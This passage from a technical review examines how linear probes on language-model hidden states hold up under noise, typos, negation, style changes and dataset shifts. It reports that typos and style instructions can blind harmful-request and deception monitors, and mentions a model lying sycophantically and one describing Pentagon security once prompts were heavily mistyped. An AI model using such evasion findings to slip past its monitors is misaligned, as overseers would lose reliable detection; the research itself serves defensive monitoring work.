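All of these measure how stable the model's behaviour is, and the result can be higher or lower than a probe's critical noise. One reason is that later layers can absorb small disturbances, whereas a linear probe's score changes immediately and in proportion to the disturbance. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated hidden states in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping their length fixed, and recorded how far the hidden states near the end of the model moved. This movement stays small at first and then climbs, so they call the angle at which it passes a threshold the plateau-breaking angle. In their example from Gemma-2-9B, concept directions such as gender and wealth produced more movement than random directions.

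They then tested whether the model responds differently to concept directions by rotating hidden states towards mixtures of two of them. If the response depends on the sum of the p-th powers of the two components, and the model is equally sensitive to both directions, then p = 2 means a mixture is as effective as either direction alone. Across six models, they found p of about 2.3 for concept directions and about 2 for random ones. With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to go about 5% further than a pure direction for the same effect. This difference is small but consistent with later layers suppressing disturbances that don't resemble a concept. Such suppression could help a probe on a late layer if the noise entered earlier, but noise added to stored hidden states reaches the probe without passing through any more layers.

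The effect of a shift on the model's answer also depends on its direction, but the relevant direction may differ from the probe's. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, show that two changes of equal length can have opposite effects on an answer, depending on how they align with what later computation uses. In Qwen3-32B, they took questions that the model got wrong only after a rewording and shifted one internal output towards its value for the original wording. This corrected 13 of 27 answers, while 108 random shifts of matched size corrected none. If later layers use a direction at right angles to w, a shift along w can flip the probe without changing the model's answer, and a shift along the direction they use can change the answer without changing the probe's output.

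## Changing the wording while the concept stays the same

Users change a model's hidden states when they mistype, use slang, or rephrase a request. To test whether a probe is robust to these changes, the tester rewrites each test example without changing the concept's value, runs the new text through the language model, and applies the frozen probe to the resulting hidden states. Unlike deleting words that indicate the concept, this rewriting should leave the evidence for the concept in place.

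### Building and checking the rewrites

La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, devised an early version of the test for probes that read grammar. They replaced one to three words of a sentence with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. From several candidates, an automatic parser helped them pick a rewrite that kept the grammatical structure. Their measure is an average of worst cases:

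D(τ) = mean over tasks and sentences of max [P(s) − P(s′)]

Here P is the probe's performance on a sentence, and the maximum runs over k rewrites s′ of the sentence s, each with τ words changed. Suppose three rewrites of one sentence lower performance by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, and three rewrites of another lower it by 0, 0 and 0.1. The average worst-case fall is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25, while the plain average is about 0.13. The maximum covers only the rewrites tried, so it understates the true worst case and tends to grow with k. Results are comparable only if they use the same τ and k.

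By this measure, the hidden states of BERT, a language model from 2018, were as brittle as older word vectors that ignore context. The rewrites were a fair test of grammar probes but would not be for probes of other concepts. For example, one turned a sentence about a "windpipe cell" into one about a "trachea cubicle". This kept the syntax but changed the meaning, so it would be useless for testing a truth probe.

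| Rewrite | How to build it | What can change the concept by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Swap letters for their keyboard neighbours, drop spaces, alter punctuation | The error turns one name or number into another |
| Synonyms | Replace a set number of words from a dictionary | The synonym belongs to a different sense of the word |
| Paraphrase | Ask a language model to reword the text, or translate it and translate it back | A detail disappears, or "some" becomes "all" |
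| Style | Ask for the same content as slang, verse or formal prose | Sarcasm reverses a claim |
| Negation | Add or remove "not" and reverse the truth label | "Not all" and "none" get confused |

People or a second language model should then label the rewrites from scratch, without seeing the probe's scores. If 5% of the rewrites change the concept's value and the tester keeps the old labels, a perfect probe appears to lose five percentage points of accuracy.

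### The model's own answer as a yardstick

A rewrite can also change how the model interprets a text, in which case a change in the probe's output may be correct. The typing-error study *Latent Undertow* checked for this by adding errors to 100 prompts in two ways and having three models answer both the clean and the mistyped versions. Another language model compared 594 pairs of answers. It judged that the model had interpreted the request the same way in 94.6% of pairs, but that the two answers were equivalent in substance in only 76.6%.

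The answers changed more when the messages contained more typos. With a few errors per message, 82% to 96% of answers were equivalent to the answers for the clean messages, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With a typo in every second word, 50% to 76% were. Llama-3.1-8B refused outright to help a user break into the Pentagon, but when half the words had typos, it went on to describe the building's security in general terms. If a probe's score changed on that message, the probe might have been tracking a real change in the model.

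To find out how often rewording changes the probe's decision but not the model's answer, the tester has to record both for each prompt. Suppose rewording 1,000 prompts changes the probe's decision on 100 of them and the model's answer on 80. The number of prompts where only the probe's decision changed could be anywhere from 20, if all 80 are among the 100, to 100, if the two groups don't overlap. *Latent Undertow* reports the two rates separately, so the overlap is unknown.

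### What a typing error does to a hidden state

*Latent Undertow* first measured how far a typo moves the hidden states. Its prompts were 100 to 300 words long, and each typo replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard without changing the number of tokens. At the edited token, the hidden state rotated by 43° to 56° on average, in all three models and at every depth measured, while its length hardly changed. The rotation faded quickly over the following tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was below 15% of its original size about ten tokens later.

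Because the length R stays roughly the same, simple geometry limits how much a rotation can change a probe's score. The old and new hidden states lie on a sphere of radius R, and the straight line between them has length

‖h′ − h‖ = 2R sin(θ/2)

where θ is the angle of rotation. The score therefore changes by at most ‖w‖·2R sin(θ/2), and the margin by at most 2R sin(θ/2). At the edited token this comes to between 0.73R and 0.94R. The probe in this study reads the last token of the user's message, where the rotation depends on the type of error and its distance.

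| Edit | Distance to the last token | Rotation there | Largest possible change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° | 0.06R |
| Neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° | 0.08R |
| Question mark to full stop | 1 token | 7.9° | 0.14R |
| Question mark to slash | 1 token | 26.4° | 0.46R |
| A different prompt altogether | – | 34.6° | 0.59R |

In short messages, every error is close to the end. A few errors in a question about the capital of France rotated the last hidden state by 44°, but the model still answered "Paris".

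By this bound, the slash cannot change the classification of an example with a margin above 0.46R. Examples with smaller margins may also keep their classification, because a rotation in a random direction would typically move a 4,096-dimensional hidden state only about 0.007R towards or away from the boundary. With several errors per message, the probe's score for the median malicious message hardly changed, but the scores of 5% of malicious messages fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

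*Latent Undertow* combined up to five edits per message, mostly near the end: two typos, a capital letter typed too early and two changes to the final punctuation. These edits changed 3.3 characters on average. The probe was trained on clean text from a collection of 168,440 messages from 29 datasets. On the edited messages, its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but its true-positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share of malicious messages it missed rose more than fivefold. The 85.4% was measured after recalibration.

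### Pooling, training on errors, and reading later

A more powerful classifier does not solve the problem. A small neural network that read the same token lost 12.5 points, about as much as the linear probe. *Latent Undertow* compares three other repairs: pooling, which combines information from many tokens; training the same linear probe at the same position on text with random errors; and reading the hidden state a few tokens later, once the effect of the error has faded.

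To let the probe read at a later position, the system appends about 30 tokens of neutral text to the user's message. The probe, retrained for this position, reads the last of these tokens. The system then discards the added text and the model answers the original message, so the user sees no difference. This added less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

The table shows how many percentage points each probe's true-positive rate, at a 1% false-positive rate, fell when errors were near the end of the message and when every second word had a typo.

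| Probe | Errors near the end | Errors throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, average of all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention pooling, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum pooling, all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |
| Linear, last token, trained on errors | 3.7 | not tested |
| Linear, read after the added text | 0.6 | not tested |

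Averaging over all tokens works when one token in a hundred is damaged, because the other 99 dilute the error. When half the words have typos, too few intact tokens remain to do this, and the network that averages does worse than the probe that uses only one token. Attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token, and maximum pooling keeps the highest values, so both can still use the intact tokens. They are the only repairs in the table with evidence of working reasonably well in both conditions.

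Training on errors recovered only 8.4 of the 12 points, even though the test used mostly the same types of error as the training. Some single edits were still as harmful as all the edits combined. For example, changing a final full stop to a slash still left the true-positive rate at 93.8%, even though the training data included this edit.

Reading later looks much better, but the evidence for it is narrower. The added text can attend to every earlier token, so its distance from the last typo may help little when the whole message is damaged. The advantage also disappeared on datasets held out from training, where *Latent Undertow* found that typos near the end lowered the detection rate by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 without it. The probe without the added text had less room to fall, because it caught only 38.9% of malicious messages before the typos, compared with 47.2% for the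 probe with it. Still, these results give no sign that reading later protects against typos outside the training distribution.

### Negation and the direction of truth

Negation tests whether a truth probe's output changes when a statement's truth value does. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) writes each fact as true and false statements, in both affirmative and negated form. The difference of means between true and false statements gives one direction for affirmative statements, t_A, and another for negated ones, t_N. Their sum points along a general truth direction, t_G, and their difference along a polarity direction, t_P.

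These directions explain why a probe trained on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones. In a model of the hidden state from Bürger and colleagues,

h = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where τ is +1 for true and −1 for false statements, p is +1 for affirmative and −1 for negated ones, and μ is the average for statements of that kind. A difference of means fitted on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. In negated statements, true and false differ along t_G − t_P. The gap between their average scores is therefore proportional to

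(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

On average, the frozen probe ranks negated statements correctly if the general component is longer than the polarity component, and in reverse if the polarity component is longer.

Whether the general truth direction or the polarity direction is longer depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7 the polarity direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more. If we treat these shares as squared lengths, a difference-of-means probe from layer 7 would mislabel most negated statements, while one from a middle layer would transfer to them.

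Training on both polarities removes t_P from the difference of means. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a general truth direction this way on Qwen3-32B and obtained an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative statements and 1.0 on negated ones. Perfect AUROCs within each group don't guarantee that one threshold works for both. Suppose affirmative statements score 3 if true and 1 if false, while negated statements score 0 if true and −2 if false. The AUROC is 1.0 within each group but 0.75 when the groups are pooled, because false affirmative statements score higher than true negated ones.

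*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones in several Llama models. It proposed that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, but it used a lenient criterion, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) also found differences between models when it changed the answer words in a query from "True/False" to "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No". This hardly affected linear probing of Llama-3.1 but had a substantial effect on Gemma-2, especially in its earlier layers.

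### Polarity consistency without labels

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) measured consistency under negation with two scores. They built pairs of one harmful and one safe statement, either by adding "not" or by rephrasing. They trained linear probes with contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels. This method makes two versions of each statement, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and trains the probe so that its outputs for the two versions add up to about 1 and one of them is close to 0.

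Each pair gives four outputs between 0 and 1. Let a and b be the outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and c and d those for the harmful statement with "Yes" and "No". The scores are

Polar Consistency = ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²]·sign(a − c)·sign(d − b)

Contradiction Index = a·c + b·d

A probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so a should be close to d, and b close to c. With a = 0.92, b = 0.08, c = 0.11 and d = 0.89, Polar Consistency is about 0.001 and the Contradiction Index is 0.17. With a = 0.74, b = 0.26, c = 0.84 and d = 0.46, the probe accepts both statements after "Yes", Polar Consistency is −0.21 and the Contradiction Index is 0.74.

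Despite its name, Polar Consistency is best when it is close to zero, and a useless probe can achieve that. If all four outputs are 0.5, Polar Consistency is exactly zero, and only the Contradiction Index of 0.5 reveals the problem. Swapping the safe and harmful statements changes neither score, so a probe that consistently accepts the harmful statements scores as well as one that consistently accepts the safe ones. The scores therefore need to be read alongside accuracy, which Sadiekh and colleagues also report. Even in the larger models, among results with an accuracy of at least 0.75, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, not far from the useless probe's 0.5.

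In a more informative control experiment, they tested 16 models on pairs built with "not", then replaced every "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The word appeared in 53% of the harmful statements and 48% of the safe ones, so its presence alone could hardly separate the classes. In the larger models, the replacement changed Polar Consistency by 0.27 and the Contradiction Index by 0.32 on average. Switching from negated pairs to a mix of negated and rephrased pairs changed them by only 0.03 and 0.07. This suggests that the hidden states combine "not" with the rest of the sentence. The comparison included only layers where the method already worked, with accuracy of at least 0.625.

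### Truth probes on unfamiliar wording

The studies of typing errors and negation mostly test whether an existing probe still works. Haller and colleagues instead refitted their probes for each rewrite, training over 2,000 probes across four datasets of true and false statements and ten models from four families.

To measure how unfamiliar each rewrite was to the model, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N)·Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

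The sum runs over the N tokens of the statement, and P is the probability the model gave to each. If a statement has two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. The OLMo models have public training data, so perplexity could be compared directly with how often sequences appear in that data. Versions of the statements with higher average perplexity tended to contain rarer sequences, with a correlation of −0.69.

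Haller and colleagues then fitted a line to the probes' AUROC as average perplexity rose from one rewrite to the next. A steep downward slope means that true and false statements quickly become harder to separate. For linear probes, the slope was negative for every Llama and OLMo model on all four datasets. It was close to zero for both Gemma models, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that truth representations degrade regardless of the model. A slope can also be flat because the probe started near chance and could not get much worse, so flatness alone does not prove robustness. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes, since its AUROC was only 0.59 on the original statements.

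The sizes of the slopes are hard to interpret. Haller and colleagues describe them as standardised, but if both variables were in units of their standard deviation, no slope could be below −1, and some of theirs are below −3. If perplexity was not standardised, a model whose perplexity rises more gets a flatter slope for the same rewrite and the same fall in AUROC. For example, a fall of 0.2 in AUROC gives a slope of −0.01 if perplexity rises by 20, but −0.002 if it rises by 100. The direction of the slopes is therefore better evidence than the ranking of models by slope.

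Translation and negation did not follow the general pattern. Translation into French or Spanish lowered the AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity. The model may have learned the facts less well in those languages, or the machine translation may have altered some of them. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the refitted probes. Earlier work had found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and Haller and colleagues' result suggests that those probes failed because they were kept frozen rather than refitted.

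They also asked the models directly whether each statement was correct and recorded the probability of that answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, both these answers and the probes became less reliable as perplexity rose. With negation, the model's answers got worse but the refitted probes did not. The information was still in the hidden states, but either the model used it less well or the question was harder to answer for some other reason.

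Finally, Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The AUROC of a non-linear probe fell about as fast as before. They take this as a sign that correct answers can rest on brittle knowledge. But the model had answered only the original questions, and it might have got many of the rewritten ones wrong.

### Deception probes under eight styles

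A change in style can alter nearly every word of an answer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026; not the Kumar behind the spuriousness score) tested how such changes affect probes on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. A linear probe on the last token of the answer distinguished the two sets of answers with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model.

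Kumar then added a sentence to both instructions, such as a request to answer in the style of a pirate. Kumar tested eight styles, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers for each. The frozen probes' average AUROC was 0.652 for the 1B model, 0.759 for 4B, 0.609 for 12B and 0.485 for 27B. In the largest model, the probe's AUROC did not exceed 0.544 for any style. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully and so overwrite the features that the probe had learned.

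To see whether the training data caused this, Kumar added answers in four styles to it and tested on the other four. The new probes reached an average AUROC of 0.979 for 4B and 0.983 for 27B. Kumar concludes that the collapse in the largest model was entirely due to narrow training, but the average scores on those four unseen styles complicate that conclusion.

| Probe | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, plain training data | 0.778 | 0.485 |
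| Second experiment, plain training data | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four styles added | 0.979 | 0.983 |

In the 27B model, most of the recovery occurred without styled answers in the probe's training data. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and the plain probe reached 0.921 there. Adding styles accounts for 0.062 of the total gain of 0.498. Kumar chose the new layer while working with styled data, so varied examples may have helped to find it. But the plain probe for the 4B model also improved, from 0.778 to 0.916, and Kumar mentions no change of layer there, so something else may have differed between the experiments. The results show that varied training helps with new styles at both sizes, but not that it caused the whole recovery.

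It is also unclear whether these probes detect deception. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" answers in the original data were correct, because the model had failed to lie. The probe scored these answers almost the same as the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both, so it probably detects the instruction to deceive. The added style leaves that instruction in place, which makes the test fair for a probe of instructions. Before using it on a probe of false answers, the tester would have to check how many of the pirate-style answers were false.

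### Brittle representation or narrow training

When a frozen probe fails on reworded text, it can mean that the model lost the concept or that the probe learned too narrow a version of it. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. In four of the five models, a linear probe separated the two copies' hidden states with an AUROC above 0.9997, but the same direction performed near chance on paraphrased questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction is tied to the questions' surface phrasing. The fine-tuning might have changed the hidden states differently on the paraphrases, or not at all, and distinguishing these possibilities would require refitting a probe on the paraphrases.

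Refitting a probe on each kind of rewrite does not show whether a single probe could work on all of them. If a rewrite swaps the positions of true and false statements in activation space, a probe refitted on either version classifies that version perfectly, but no single linear probe works on both. The model keeps the information but stores it differently for each wording, as it does with negation in layers where the polarity direction dominates. To rule this out, the tester trains one probe on several kinds of rewrite and tests it on an unseen kind. If that probe succeeds where the original failed, the original training was too narrow.

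Kumar's test on unseen styles is of this sort, and its results favour narrow training as one cause and the choice of layer as another. Neither narrow training nor a loss of the user's intent within the model explains the typing-error results well. The linear probe recovered almost completely when it read later tokens, so the model had not lost the intent. Training on errors at the original position recovered less, so narrow training was only part of the problem. The rest came from reading a single token that a nearby typo could disturb.

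Haller and colleagues have the best evidence for a brittle representation, because their probes did worse even when trained on the rewritten text, and in Llama 3.1 8B the model's own answers also got worse. But these probes read only the last token of each statement, which *Latent Undertow* found to be a fragile place to read. They also used the layer that had worked best on the original wording, and another layer may have worked better on the rewrites. Refitting the probes at every layer, with attention pooling over all tokens, would address both problems. If AUROC still fell on rewrites that people can easily judge true or false, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the probe.

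## Moving the probe to new datasets and tasks

Rewording a question leaves its facts and its source as they were. A new dataset changes the topics, the difficulty, the style and often the method of labelling, all at once. To find out how much change a probe can take, testers keep the test examples fixed and move the training data further away in steps:

1. Same dataset: the probe trains on other examples from the test dataset.
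2. One dataset left out: it trains on a mix of many datasets, some of them for the same task, but not on the test dataset.
3. Another dataset of the same task: it trains on a single different source.
4. Other tasks: it trains on, say, summaries and has to judge answers to questions.

Every step should use the same number of training examples, because otherwise a drop in the score could come from having less data.

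### Reading a train-by-test table

With several labelled datasets, a tester can train one probe on each and score every probe on all of them. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) provides a small example. A language model wrote programs and then answered Yes or No when asked whether each one was correct. A linear probe read the hidden state just before the answer and predicted whether this verdict was right. The problems were the same in three programming languages, but no problem appeared in both training and test data. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its last row uses the probability that the model gave to its own Yes or No instead of a probe.

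| Trained on | Tested on Python | Tested on C++ | Tested on Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.670 | 0.628 | 0.636 |
| C++ | 0.636 | 0.874 | 0.701 |
| Java | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.740 |
| No probe | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Comparing scores along a row can mislead because the test sets differ in difficulty. The Python probe loses at most 0.042 when tested on the other two languages, but it does no better there than the model's own confidence. The C++ probe loses 0.238 on Python and still slightly beats the baseline. Comparing scores down a column keeps the difficulty fixed. In the C++ column, the refitted probe reaches 0.874 and the Python probe 0.628, so the hidden states contain a lot of information that the Python probe's weights don't capture.

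The probe's performance dropped more when the kind of programming problem changed than when the language changed. LiveCodeBench consists of algorithmic puzzles, and BigCodeBench of practical tasks that call software libraries. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench had an AUROC of 0.699 on that dataset but 0.480 on BigCodeBench, where the model's confidence scored 0.552. When the probe was trained on BigCodeBench, its AUROC fell from 0.639 on that dataset to 0.516 on LiveCodeBench, where confidence scored 0.669.

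Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the program itself passed its tests, and these transferred better. The probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.656 on BigCodeBench, close to the 0.688 of a probe trained there, although confidence alone reached 0.650. Much of this success comes from recognising hard problems. Suppose nine of ten programs pass on an easy problem and one of ten on a hard one. A score that only separates the easy problem from the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over all twenty programs, but it can't rank two programs for the same problem. Picking the best of ten programs for one problem therefore depends on AUROC within problems. When the language changed, this was only 0.58 to 0.64 for every method tested, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when all problems were pooled.

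One variant of the verdict probe was more robust on Qwen3-Coder. It used only six dimensions, chosen because copying them from one run into another changed the model's verdict. When the language changed, its AUROC averaged 0.728, compared with 0.668 for the ordinary probe, while random six-dimensional subspaces did no better than the ordinary probe. But the variant had no significant advantage on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and its AUROC was 0.485 when it was moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench.

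### ProbeDrift and the prediction-rejection ratio

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* turns the ladder into a test framework called ProbeDrift, and its experiments involved training over 2,000 probes. The probes estimate whether an answer that the model has just given is correct. The grade for each answer comes from AlignScore, a program that compares it with a reference answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. AUROC needs yes-or-no labels, so ProbeDrift uses the prediction-rejection ratio instead. The tester discards answers one by one, least trusted first, and records the average grade of those that remain. The area A under the resulting curve gives

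PRR = (A_probe − A_random)/(A_oracle − A_random)

where the oracle discards the worst answers first. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0 on average.

With two correct answers and one wrong one, the average grade starts at 2/3. The oracle discards the wrong answer first, so its averages are 2/3, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.889. Random discarding stays at 0.667 on average. A probe that discards a correct answer first and the wrong one second has averages of 2/3, 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 0.722. Its PRR is 0.25 and its AUROC is 0.5. PRR penalises errors among the most trusted answers more heavily, so a fall of 0.2 in PRR isn't equivalent to a fall of 0.2 in AUROC.

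ProbeDrift has six test datasets, three with answers of about two words and three with answers of about 37 words. Every probe trains on 1,800 examples. The table describes the five settings for a question-answering test set. For summaries, the two tasks swap roles. The table also gives the average PRR of the strongest simple probe, which reads a middle layer. In the last row, the score is the probability that the model assigned to its whole answer.

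| Setting | Training data | Llama-3.1-8B, short | Gemma-2-9B, short | Llama-3.1-8B, long | Gemma-2-9B, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 1,800 examples from the test dataset | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| One left out | 200 from each of nine others | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 1,800 medical questions | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Several datasets, other task | 600 from each of three sets of summaries | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
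| One dataset, other task | 1,800 summaries of chats | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| No probe | none | 0.57 | 0.64 | −0.01 | −0.10 |

For short answers, the probe beats plain sequence probability only on the dataset it was trained on, and on Gemma it doesn't beat it even there. Only one of the eleven trained methods compared beat sequence probability after any shift. It did so by 0.02, and it uses sequence probability as one of its inputs. For long answers, sequence probability is useless, and the probe loses nearly all its predictive power when its training data doesn't include the test dataset.

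Scores don't always fall as the training data becomes less similar to the test data. On Llama, the probe trained on a single dataset of medical questions averaged 0.26 on the three short-answer datasets, while the one trained on summaries averaged 0.35. The gap comes from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, where the medical probe scored 0.03 and the summary probe 0.33. On the other two datasets, their averages were almost equal, at 0.365 and 0.355. The medical questions evidently weren't similar to the test data, even though both are classed as question answering. The main results come from one random seed. In a check with five seeds on three datasets, the average for the other-task setting had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the smaller gaps in the table may be noise.

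### What the linear probes did

The probe in that table is a four-layer neural network. A reduced version of the test compared it with linear probes on the same hidden states, using three test datasets and averaging results over the two language models.

| Probe | Same dataset | One left out | Other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer network | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
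| Linear, least squares on main components | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Linear, least squares with a penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Linear, plain least squares | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

A linear probe trained by gradient descent transferred to another task as well as the network did, and much better than the exact least-squares solutions. This fits the earlier warning about unpenalised least squares, since gradient descent changes the weights only slowly in directions in which the data hardly vary.

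These probes were all applied to new data without refitting. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* tests how much refitting helps, using a strongly regularised linear model with two components. On Llama, when the linear model was fitted on the same dataset it was tested on, the rank correlation between its predictions and the grades of held-out answers was 0.52 for SciQ (science questions) and 0.54 for TriviaQA. When it was fitted on summaries, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.27. For PubmedQA, which has biomedical questions with long answers, the correlation was 0.35 when the linear model was fitted on PubmedQA and −0.09 when it was fitted on summaries. Refitting thus recovers much of the correlation lost by using weights from another task, though the correlation for PubmedQA is modest even after refitting.

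### Choices that matter only after the move

Some design choices barely affect a probe's score on familiar data but strongly affect its score on new datasets or tasks. With the four-layer network, the middle layer scored 0.58 and the last layer 0.52 on the same dataset, but 0.25 and −0.05 on another task. Layers near the middle were the most robust in five of six language models, while later layers did better in Qwen-2.5-3B. A developer who picks a layer by its validation score on familiar data would see little of this difference in robustness.

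Pooling shows the same pattern. Averaged over the six models, a probe on the mean of all response tokens scored 0.59 on the dataset it was trained on, and a probe on the last response token scored 0.57. On another task, they scored 0.20 and 0.08. In a smaller comparison with two models, a probe on a randomly chosen response token scored 0.20 on another task, compared with 0.09 for the last-token probe, but it did far worse than the last-token probe on the training dataset.

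The choice of training label matters most for long answers. On PubmedQA, probes trained and scored with AlignScore reached 0.39 when trained on the same dataset, 0.04 when it was left out of training, and 0.19 when trained on another task. When GPT-5 graded the answers for both training and scoring, the values were 0.69, 0.31 and 0.46. Probes trained on GPT-5's grades but scored with AlignScore were near or below chance, even on the same dataset. The two graders evidently measure different things. Some of Llama's answers to PubmedQA were a bare "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gave these low grades, so a probe could have learned to detect the form of the answer. The sharp drop in performance on long answers is therefore partly a failure to predict AlignScore, and it overstates how poorly probes for correctness transfer.

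Since sequence probability holds up on short answers, a system could rely on it more as the input becomes less familiar. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* tests such a back-off rule. It computes each example's Mahalanobis distance from the training data, which takes the spread of the data in each direction into account, and ranks this distance among those of the N training examples. With R = rank/(N + 1), the weights are

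weight of sequence probability = min(R + 0.5, 1)

weight of the probe = 1 − weight of sequence probability

An example at R = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from sequence probability and 30% from the probe, and one beyond the median distance gets its whole score from sequence probability. On short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on the same dataset and 0.61 with one dataset left out, better than either the probe or sequence probability alone. In the three harder settings it scored 0.57 on Llama and 0.64 on Gemma, the same as the baseline, so it was robust there only because it stopped using the probe. Switching the probe off hurts performance on long answers. Even on the same dataset, the combination lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.20 on Llama and to 0.03 on Gemma.

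### Separating style, specialty and corpus

When a probe fails on a new dataset, any difference between the datasets could be responsible. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* tries to change these differences one at a time. It pairs each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with a correct and a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. Logistic probes for four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters were trained on the textbook versions of 400 questions, and their average AUROC on the other 100 was 0.775.

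| Change | Average loss in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Eight unseen medical specialties | 0.031 |
| Three other writing styles | 0.095 |
| Medical questions from MMLU, a general exam collection | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, questions from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

Specialty and style together can't explain all of the loss on MedMCQA, since even a pessimistic sum of their effects is only 0.149. The format of the questions doesn't explain it either. When Sonnet rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as patient cases like those in MedQA, without changing the answers, the AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original questions. By elimination, the medical study attributes the remaining loss to how the exam's writers construct their questions, most plausibly to how they write the wrong answers.

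Another of its results suggests a different cause. When Sonnet rewrote the answers as well as the questions, the same frozen probe scored 0.727 on MedMCQA. A probe refitted on these rewritten items scored 0.766, though on only 40 examples. The MedQA training examples had also been rewritten by Sonnet, while the original MedMCQA items had not. When both datasets had been rewritten, then, refitting gained about 0.04 rather than 0.20. Much of the apparent difference between the datasets could come from the wording of the answers, or from traces that Sonnet leaves when it rewrites right and wrong answers. Scoring the frozen probe on MedQA questions in their original wording would show how much of the difference comes from the rewriting.

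As a baseline, the experimenters also asked each model whether the answer was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". The probe beat this baseline by 0.04 to 0.05 on the two smaller models, but the two methods were within 0.01 of each other on the two larger ones.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, asked whether one truth direction works for different kinds of truth. They collected true and false claims of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. Logistic probes on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and transferred well to the other four. Probes trained on definitions, for example, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

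Two further datasets broke this pattern. For sycophantic lying, the researchers first asked the model science questions without any context. They then asked again with the biography of an expert who preferred a certain answer. The model lied if it abandoned its original answer for the expert's. In the honest control, the expert preferred the answer the model had given anyway. For inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as the lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on both datasets. A probe trained on inverted lying and tested on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.28, well below chance. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. (The failure on sycophancy was milder in the base model, before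 its developer trained it for chat.)

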